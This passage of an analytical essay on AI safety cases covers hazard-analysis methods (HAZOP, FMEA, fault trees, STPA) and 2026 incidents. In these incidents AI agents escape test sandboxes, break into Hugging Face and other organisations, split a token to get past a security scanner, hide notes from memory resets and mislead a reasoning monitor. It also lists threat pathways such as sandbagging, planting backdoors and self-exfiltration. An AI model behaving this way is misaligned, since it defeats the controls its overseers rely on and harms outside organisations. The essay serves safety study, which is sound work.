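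A complete version of the case would have had to show on its first page that the engineers had not finished assessing at least 40% of the hazards, including H73, a fire that could destroy the aircraft. Its conclusion could not then have been that the Nimrod was safe. A commander who read that page could have told the engineers to resolve H73 first, or told crews to keep hot air out of the duct in flight until they had.

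Haddon-Cave concluded that the armed forces had developed a culture of "paper safety", in which people produced safety cases for the sake of having them. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". A shorter Nimrod safety case could also have been more complete, because the missing fact fits in one sentence and the bulk of the reports made it easier to overlook. The "home-grown" principle is more demanding than brevity, because it requires the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to help write its safety case. The Review found that the Ministry had not involved them enough in BAE's work.

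### Anthropic's unfiltered contractors

Nobody at Anthropic appears to have hidden anything. Like other developers, the company pays many people to talk to its models and judge the answers, then uses their judgements to train and test later versions. Most of these people work for outside vendors and use the models through what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The great majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.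 Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors, many of which had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

The cause was a flag on the platforms' traffic that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing the classifiers would have caught reached anyone who might review it. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, the logs would have filled up with unblocked harmful requests, and an engineer would probably have asked why. With both off, the platforms looked as if nobody had ever asked a harmful question. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when two controls that seem to back each other up fail because both depend on the same thing.

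Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when the classifiers had been off on its human feedback platforms for about nine months. In the report, Anthropic set out to evaluate how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risk, but it now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Unlike the chatbot example's claim about the app, the February conclusion had no limit on its scope, so omitting the platforms made it wrong. Anthropic corrected it in the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, rating the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low.

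(The August report contains another change from very low to low, for the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. That one has a different explanation. Anthropic made it mainly out of uncertainty, after the summer's incidents in tests of models' hacking ability.)

The February report was written without knowledge of the flag, but a competent developer could have found it. Someone at Anthropic had created the flag and presumably knew that it exempted internal traffic. Somebody else had connected the platforms to the models. A complete case would have listed every route by which a person can reach a model, including routes that no customer uses, along with who can use each route, who checks those people, and which controls run. It would also have included evidence that the controls work, such as the result of sending a plainly harmful request down each route to see whether the filter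 stops it. That test takes a few minutes per route, and the feedback platforms would have failed it in May 2025.

### What a search of the transcripts could show

Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could check them for misuse. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

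This is good evidence about ordinary contractors, but weaker evidence about the attacker Anthropic describes, who gets hired as a red-teamer. Subtracting the 757 and the 62 leaves 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 30, or about one in thirteen. If ten of the 378 had come from someone who intended harm, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43 per cent of the time. Even reading all 378 might not have settled the matter, because red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous information, and a malicious request looks much like a professional one. The transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag are reassuring only if the model rarely misses harmful content.

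Anthropic's most useful conclusion is that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An example with invented figures shows why this reasoning is sound. Suppose a company is 80 per cent confident that its internal checks are good. If they are good, a gap like this one has a 10 per cent chance of lasting eleven months, and if they are poor, the chance is 60 per cent. Overall, a given gap has a 20 per cent chance of lasting that long. Once the company discovers a gap that did, its confidence in the checks should fall to 40 per cent, and the chance that any other gap would last as long doubles to 40 per cent. Turning off the flag doesn't lower that chance, because the discovery was evidence that the checks are poor. The company can lower it only by improving the checks or by searching specifically for other gaps.

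Other problems in the same report support the inference. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the tests in which Claude attacked outside organisations had given it unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its records. It also found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had not worked for several generations of models. In both cases, a control that people believed was working had been off or incomplete for a long time.

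On the feedback platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but its own monitoring had not flagged it.

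thezvi draws a practical lesson for anyone who hears that an attacker "got around" a company's classifiers. Most people would picture a clever prompt that fools the filter. It may be at least as likely that the attacker found a route on which the filter never ran. A developer that spends its whole testing budget on clever prompts would learn nothing about such routes.

Anthropic published all of this voluntarily, and says it did so partly to encourage other developers to check for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, though rivals may not have looked for such gaps. The August report may also be incomplete. Claude, which Anthropic asked to review the draft, objected that the company had blacked out an important incident entirely.

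### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appears in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Independent researchers also reported security flaws to OpenAI, which at first dismissed their reports. The company now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

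This warning was fairly specific, since it concerned one control (monitoring) in one setting (tests of new models). A large company can't stop work for every worried e-mail, but somebody could have checked this one in a day by asking which test runs had a monitor and who read the alerts. The executives addressed only the schedule in their answer, which has no bearing on whether the risk exists.

The tests then produced more warnings. The models worked as agents, which could carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had set up many of the runs so that the agents could not reach the internet or one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

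| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
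| 4–5 July | An internal service crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the tests, and traced the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. That was two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue and more than six weeks after the first sighting. On 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert, Hugging Face announced a breach.

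While looking for answers to the test, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), records that no customer data was lost. Inside OpenAI, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the agents had reached more outside organisations than it first reported, as ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) records.

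### What the staff could have known on 27 June

OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight makes the on-call decision look worse than it was. Agents often take odd shortcuts in tests, a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, and the people on call had to decide quickly.

A written safety case for the tests would have made that decision easier, because it would have needed a claim such as "agents in these runs cannot reach the internet or one another". Observations in late May showed that this claim was false. Someone with the claim in front of them on 27 June could have seen that the argument for running the test no longer held, and stopped until it was repaired, without having to guess how dangerous a few messages between agents were. Without such a claim, the staff treated each event as a separate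 fault. In early July they fixed the weaknesses they had found and started again, and within a day or so the agents had found new ones. The repairs removed particular routes but did not restore any reason to believe that the agents were isolated.

The knowledge was also spread across OpenAI's staff. One team had seen the forbidden internet access in May, and the responders on 27 June knew that agents were passing messages. Yet OpenAI says that the messages and their significance were not apparent to the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July. Apparently no single person knew enough to stop the tests, although the staff did between them. A register of defeaters would have given them all one place to record what they had seen. It would also have included the executives' answer to the two employees, so that others could challenge it.

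The e-mails' complaint about monitoring was also well founded. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the breach as unsafe, but they were not running during these tests. The company had a reason to leave some of them off, because a filter that stops a model from hacking would also stop the test from measuring how well the model can hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a human, since it would barely change the score. A complete safety case would have listed each safeguard left off during the tests and explained what replaced it.

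OpenAI's training of its models had a further weakness. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. The models therefore had some practice in getting round obstacles before the hacking test. A safety case that began at the test would have missed this, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan make the same objection to most frontier AI safety cases.

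### OpenAI's response

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the research model that had caused most of the damage and delayed its main training runs. Under its plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, the company is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using much more computing power for monitors that read the models' reasoning. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation but added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

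Most of these measures are technical, and they would probably have prevented this breach, but it is less clear whether they would have got the two employees a better answer. OpenAI says its technical report covers technical lessons and that it is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests. That review matters more for completeness than the new sandboxes, because a company with excellent monitoring can still run an unsafe test if the person who reads the alert has no authority to stop the test or has been told that the release date comes first.

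Axios reports that in August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents presumably include any reasons the on-call staff wrote down on 27 June for letting the test continue.

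## How are vulnerabilities found, and how many are missed?

Testing every route would have exposed Anthropic's unfiltered platforms, but someone first had to think of listing the routes. Engineers have been developing procedures for that kind of thinking since the 1940s. AI developers had not visibly adopted any of them by 2025. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of finding hazards.

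*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) reviews four of the main procedures for finding hazards: HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees and STPA. They differ mostly in where the analyst starts, which is easiest to see by applying all four to the same system.

Mylius's example is a coding agent that an AI company uses for its own research. The agent reads and writes the company's code, runs experiments and browses the web. A smaller, more trusted model scores its work for suspiciousness, and a human auditor checks whatever scores too high. Software clears the agent's memory after each task, and a security team can shut the agent down. The company mainly worries that the agent will send secret code to someone outside.

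### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. MacGregor's *Results Matter* lists the usual steps. People who design, run and maintain a plant meet over a drawing of it and divide it into sections. For each section, they state what it is meant to do, then use short guide words to imagine deviations, such as "no flow" or "more pressure". For each deviation, they look for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommend changes if the safeguards look too weak.

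For the agent, one section could be the step in which the monitor sends suspicious work to the auditor before it runs.

| Guide word | What would go wrong | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| No | The auditor never receives the suspicious work | The queue crashes, and the software lets work through by default |
| More | The auditor receives 400 items a day instead of 40 and starts skimming | An update makes the monitor oversensitive |
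| Part of | The auditor sees the changed lines but not the file they call | The review page shortens long changes |
| As well as | The auditor also receives the agent's arguments for approval | The agent can write comments on its own work |
| Late | The auditor sees the work after it has run | Somebody shortened the waiting time to speed up research |
| Other than | The auditor approves one version and another one runs | The agent can still edit the file while it waits |

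The last row shows the kind of problem HAZOP is good at finding. An engineer designing an approval step probably won't think of the file changing after approval, but the guide word prompts the team to look for a way it could. However, the method only examines what the drawing shows. If researchers can also start the agent from their own laptops, without the monitor, and the drawing omits this, the team won't find this route by applying guide words.

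### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe how a team with mixed expertise maps the process, lists the ways each step can fail, and notes the causes and effects of each failure. The team then scores the failures and recommends changes.

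The software that resets the agent's memory might fail to clear it, clear only part of it, or clear it halfway through a task. If the reset fails unnoticed, the agent can build up knowledge across tasks and use it to plan a theft that no single task would reveal. FMEA is good at finding unnoticed failures like this one because the team has to ask about every part, even the routine ones.

The scoring is weaker. The team rates each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three numbers. For example, a failed memory reset that scores 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 5 for difficulty of detection gets a total of 100. A slow audit queue that scores 3, 8 and 5 gets 120, so a minor problem ranks above a possibly catastrophic one. Shebl and colleagues explain that multiplying the scores is invalid because they are only rankings,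 so a 4 is worse than a 2 but need not be twice as bad. A team that uses the product to choose which failures go into its safety case can leave out a serious vulnerability it has already found.

FMEA also tends to miss harm that requires several failures at once, and harm that occurs even when every part works as intended.

### Fault trees

An analyst drawing a fault tree starts with the harm at the top, such as "secret code leaves the company", and works backwards. The analyst writes the events that could cause it underneath, joined by AND where all of them are necessary and by OR where any one is enough. For the code to leak, the agent has to produce work that would leak it AND that work has to get past the checks. It gets past if the monitor misses it, OR if the monitor flags it and the auditor approves it anyway.

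The tree can carry probabilities. Say the monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful work and the auditor wrongly approves 20 per cent of what the monitor flags. The chance that a harmful piece of work gets through is then

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.28, or 28 per cent.

The tree shows that the auditor never sees what the monitor misses, so it would be wrong to multiply 10 per cent by 20 per cent and get 2 per cent, as if the two checked everything independently. Fault trees are also the best of the four methods for finding common causes of failure. The flag that turned off both blocking and logging at Anthropic would have appeared in two branches of a tree, and an analyst who noticed this would have had reason to worry.

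But a tree covers only the harm at the top. Even a perfect tree for stolen code would not show whether the agent might delete the company's data.

### STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for systems in which software and people send each other commands. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and fault trees are based on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are now incomplete, because computers run so much and people do different jobs. She also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so she has a stake in the argument, but the coding agent supports it fairly well, since it could do a great deal of damage without any component failing.

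Mylius works through the method's four stages for the agent. The first is to list the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, and follows one hazard, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside. The next stage is to diagram who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back, including teams and managers as well as the software.

In the third stage the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. For the command "shut down the agent", the four standard questions produce these answers:

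- The security team doesn't give the command while code is leaking.
- It gives the command when nothing is wrong.
- It gives the command too late.
- It keeps the agent switched off for longer than necessary.

The last stage is to work out why each of these might happen. Mylius explains that a shutdown might come late because the company urgently wants the agent's results, and the security team either persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough or lacks the authority to overrule the heads of research.

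Mylius published this the year before OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the hacking test continue. Outsiders can't tell whether pressure to release the models on time affected that advice. But anyone at OpenAI who had done this exercise for the company's own tests would have had to write down who could stop a test and what might make them hesitate.

In another of Mylius's scenarios, no part is broken. The software clears the agent's memory correctly, but the agent has hidden notes for itself in ordinary project files, where it is allowed to write.

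The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is thin. Mylius compares the results with an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same agent, but that sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the extra causes. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Fixing these would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but it doesn't show how many incidents the engineers would have missed.

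STPA also breaks the work into small, well-defined questions, and Mylius expects language models to answer more and more of them. A developer could now have a model apply the four questions to every command in the company overnight. This would help most with the tedious work that tires human teams, and less where the analysis depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Ten runs of one model are also no substitute for ten separate teams, because the runs are likely to miss the same things.

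### Using what other people know

All four methods depend on the imagination of the people using them, and a checklist adds other people's experience. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, relies mainly on such lists. Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are topics the author of the safety case has to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives their four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. The standard leaves the design of the vehicle to the manufacturer and uses the prompts to keep teams from overlooking something important. A similar list for coding agents might include "ways to start the agent without the monitor" and "places where the agent can store notes". The lists in UL 4600 are explicitly non-exhaustive, so answering every prompt doesn't prove that a team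 has finished.

A Danish experiment suggests that checklists help people find hazards. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, carried out hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs) of two designs for a chemical plant and used a printed list of common causes only for the second. For the parts both designs shared, they recorded 9 possible disturbances without the list and 19 with it. Some of the improvement must have come from practice, since the same people had already analysed similar equipment. The list was most useful late in long sessions, when the team was losing patience. At the end of the project, the team spent 20 minutes on a much bigger checklist, which drew on some 2,000 accident reports, and found one more hazard.

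Incident databases serve the same purpose, but with less analysis. Their quality depends on what gets reported, and AI companies have been reluctant to report incidents.

Red teams attack the actual system, so they can find weaknesses that no drawing would show. But they attack only what the company tells them to, so a red team hired to break the chatbot app in the earlier example would not have tested the business channel. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for each weakness they report, brings in far more people with far more varied ideas. But outsiders can usually reach only public products, so they could not have looked for bugs in the internal coding agent.

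For internal systems, the best source may be the staff. In one of MacGregor's cases, a HAZOP team named five causes that an engineer working from the drawings had not listed. The causes involved equipment location, cleaning schedules and special maintenance, and only people who worked at the site could have known about them. At an AI company, such people might include an engineer who knows that everyone switches off the monitor when it slows work before a deadline, or employees like the two at OpenAI who complained about unmonitored tests. Asking them takes little effort, but the company then has to act on what they report.

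### How much did the searches miss?

Taylor and colleagues also measured how complete their own search was. In 1980 they analysed the design of a distillation unit for Grindsted Products, a Danish chemical company, before the unit existed. They then recorded what was discovered when the company started it up that November.

HAZOP found 35 per cent of the about 200 significant hazards in the drawings. The team then went through the operating instructions step by step and asked what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. Adding this "action error analysis" raised the figure to 99 per cent. HAZOP led to 12 design changes, and the action error analysis led to 23.

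HAZOP did badly partly because the team carried it out before the operating instructions existed. The unit also had no single normal state. It filled, heated, distilled under vacuum, emptied and rinsed, and a valve position that was right for one stage could be dangerous in the next. The coding agent has no single normal state either, because it gets updated, restarted, moved to new machines and recovered after crashes. A team that studied only an ordinary working day would miss the possibility of an engineer restarting the agent at night and forgetting the monitor.

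Start-up then revealed about 20 more hazards that nobody could have found on a drawing, which reduced the share found at the desk to about 90 per cent. The start-up checks also showed that a single electrical fault could have opened the valve at the bottom of the kettle and released boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem during design, but the note about it was ambiguous, and the engineers fixed only part of the problem. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse its own solutions again after adopting them.

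The figure of 90 per cent is an upper limit, because it assumes that no further hazards were waiting. Taylor and colleagues wrote immediately after start-up and called their work a "half term report". (Statistical methods can estimate how many remain.)

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and took 18 more from a database. For each incident, they judged whether four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified the factors that contributed to it. They judged that the methods would have identified 55 per cent of these factors overall. The figure was 66 per cent for physical equipment, 49 per cent for human actions, and 33 per cent for management and the flow of information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators misreading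 the state of the plant were the hardest to find.

These scores are probably too high, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they judged whether a team would have foreseen it. The low score for management is the most worrying for AI developers, because the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 were largely management failures.

Shebl and colleagues made a similar comparison with real teams. In 2009, a team at each of two English teaching hospitals carried out an FMEA on the use of two powerful antibiotics. The hospitals' incident records for the previous three years contained 22 relevant reports, and the teams had listed the failures described in 13 of them (59 per cent). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type in the records. The percentage is rough because there were so few reports. The teams thought hard about how staff might give the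 drugs wrongly but overlooked that staff might not give them at all. HAZOP's first guide word, "no", prompts teams to consider this kind of failure, and checking the hospitals' own incident records would also have revealed it.

MacGregor reports that the US Chemical Safety Board studied 21 major accidents between 1998 and 2008, and that the most common contributing factor was a credible cause that the hazard review had failed to identify. He also compared hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs) of two oil and gas facilities with a rival method that he promotes. The HAZOP listed 58 distinct causes against the rival's 93 at the first facility, and 67 against 119 at the second. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and he chose the comparison. At the first facility, the HAZOP team matched the rival method on the first two sections, then fell to 39 per cent of its count on the third and 20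 per cent on the last. MacGregor suspects that the team was tired or short of time. The second facility showed no such decline, so the pattern may be chance, but starting with the most dangerous section would be an easy precaution.

### Would another team find the same things?

For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had separate analysts study the same object in parallel. He traced many of their omissions to the nature of the search. In practice, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) works more like a set of rules of thumb than the algorithm it resembles, so what a team finds depends on who is in it.

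*Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) provides a more recent example. Thirteen pharmacists at a hospital in Colombo were divided into two teams with similar experience, and each team carried out an FMEA of how the pharmacy dispensed medicines. One team listed 48 possible failures and the other listed 42. The paper's table shows 24 failures common to both lists, although the paper also gives this number as 69, which is impossible because neither list was that long. Only the first team listed medicine going into an unlabelled packet, and only the second listed pre-packed medicine passing its expiry date. Both are ordinary risks. All the pharmacists worked in the same department and the same researcher chaired both teams' meetings, so fully independent teams might have differed more.

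This is a strong argument for having two small teams instead of one large one. The second team's list will probably contain something new, and the overlap between the two lists gives the company some idea of how thorough each search was.

Many searches for vulnerabilities never happen. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed 8 analyses. They dropped 7 of the others for lack of time. A missing search needn't ruin a safety case if the author records it. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argued that an analyst should know which types of hazard the search has covered and which nobody has investigated yet.

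### What OpenAI's tests did not capture

AI developers look for vulnerabilities mainly by testing their models before release, and two of them reported in 2026 on problems those tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that none of the existing tests had caught.

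In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to block outside access), then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up.

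The earlier tests may well have been right about the earlier models. A leaky sandbox is fairly safe with a model that stops at the first obstacle, but becomes dangerous with a more persistent one. A list of vulnerabilities can therefore go out of date even if the controls it covers don't change.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it spotted a login token in the model's code. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while the program was running. It wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner. The scanner had worked as designed, so an FMEA that covered only the ways it could break would have missed the problem. Each step also looked acceptable by itself. The harm came from the sequence, but OpenAI had built its checks around single actions.

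OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low severity. The replays are good evidence about failures that OpenAI already knew of, but weaker evidence about kinds it has not yet seen.

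OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so part of the search must happen during limited, monitored use. That seems right, but it means testing in the first users' workplace, and this search ended with an unauthorised post on a public website. The lesson also spread too slowly within the company. Other agents had already broken into Hugging Face by the time OpenAI published its account.

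### Anthropic's search for escapes

OpenAI disclosed that breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking whether the same thing had happened to its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. (thezvi gives 141,006 as the number of times Claude had unintended internet access, but it is the number of runs that Anthropic reviewed because Claude *could* have got online.)

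In each incident, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting to look, so they had been missed because nobody had looked earlier. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

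The review's first search missed some runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, which took place in January. Anthropic's staff found these runs in August while gathering records for METR to examine. Anthropic explained in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

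Finding all four known incidents again is a useful check, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Using a model as the reader also calls for some caution. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as taking place in a simulation.

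Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models' behaviour had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise with conflicting clues about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted limits. It has now added one, and thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

The problem lay at the boundary between Anthropic's staff and Irregular's. In Taylor and colleagues' plant, hazards were also especially easy to overlook at the boundary of the analysis, where one team's drawing stopped. They advised choosing that boundary by asking which hazards it would leave out and why. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that a new classifier now monitors test runs as they happen. If a model unexpectedly reaches the internet,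 the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

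## Can a case show that its list of vulnerabilities is complete?

After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, US Representative Casar's office asked whether the company could "now affirm that these three incidents are the only ones". By September, a fourth had come to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search found no others as serious, which is a weaker assurance than the office had asked for.

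Searching can't prove that no vulnerabilities are left to find, but a developer can give reasons to think that few are left. It might argue that it divided up all the possibilities and dealt with each part, that it followed a recognised method, that separate teams found the same vulnerabilities, or that surprises have become rare.

### Dividing up all the possibilities

An author can make any list of vulnerabilities exhaustive by adding "everything else" at the bottom. For the chatbot filter, an author could list "harmful requests in English" and "harmful requests not in English", which together cover every harmful request. The company might then test the first category thoroughly and write "low risk" beside the second. The list would be logically complete, but nobody would have examined ciphers, pictures of text or thousands of other languages.

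A division is more useful when the author has a reason to think that its "everything else" category is empty. For example, an engineer can list every route by which a request reaches the chatbot, then set up the network to refuse requests from anywhere else. This works because the company built and controls the network. The same method doesn't work for the ideas that a determined person or a capable model might have, because no company controls those.

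Another approach is to find something that every dangerous pathway would need. DeepMind does this in its scheming case, arguing that a misaligned model needs both stealth and awareness of its situation to do severe harm. If that premise is true, it covers even pathways that nobody has imagined. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that such premises are easy to find. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous. Under its safety framework, DeepMind looks for the minimal set of capabilities that a model must have to cause a given harm, but Collman and his co-authors reply that there may be no such set. A model could help to engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn any skill quickly, or is very good at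 planning and delegating. A developer that tested only for knowledge of biology would miss the other two.

### Anthropic's Claim 7

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an unusually explicit claim that a list is good enough. The claim is part of the section on misalignment, which roughly means computation in a model that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The section mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic has no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In effect, Anthropic splits the risk of catastrophe into three parts:

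total risk = risk from listed pathways + risk from unlisted pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that somebody plants on purpose. The other two terms cover misalignment that arises by itself during training. The listed pathways fall into four pairs:

- Safety research: the model quietly works below its ability on many projects, or undermines a particular one.
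- Future models: it leaves back doors in code for later misaligned models to use, or poisons the data that will train them.
- Escape from control: it copies itself to outside computers, or keeps running secretly on Anthropic's own.
- Other organisations: it undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Claims 1 to 6 in the report concern these eight pathways, and Claim 8 concerns engineered misalignment. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", has to cover everything else.

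An incomplete list can leave out most of the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the listed pathways carry a risk of 0.1 per cent, the unlisted ones 1 per cent, and engineered misalignment 0.2 per cent, for a total of 1.3 per cent. If Anthropic made the listed pathways ten times safer, the total would fall only to 1.21 per cent. As a developer reduces the risks on its list, unlisted risks make up a larger share of what remains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes a related point about Claim 8. He argues that Anthropic can't rate the total risk as "very low" when it rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", because a sum of risks is at least as large as any of its parts. He also notes that Anthropic refers back to Claim 7 in its argument about irreversible harm, which considers only the two pathways for escaping control.

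Anthropic gives the claim about two pages, compared with about twelve for the claim that the models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody knows of. First, it says that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could play out and that the eight pathways cover what they came up with. This is evidence of effort. Second, it argues for each pathway that the harm is unlikely or that the company would notice and stop it. These arguments are about listed pathways, so they support a claim about unlisted ones only if the unlisted ones are similar.

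*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) more modestly describes the pathways in an earlier list, from Anthropic's pilot report, as "representative". That list had nine pathways, after six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. One of the pathways in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) was leaks that sabotage the developer, which later lists dropped. Anthropic's February 2026 report had eight pathways and a section called "Other pathways". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, had six and a similar section. These changes don't show that any of the lists was wrong, since an author may have good reasons to merge or drop an entry. But to call a list "sufficient", an author has to show that the unlisted pathways add little risk, whereas "representative" requires showing that they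 resemble the listed ones.

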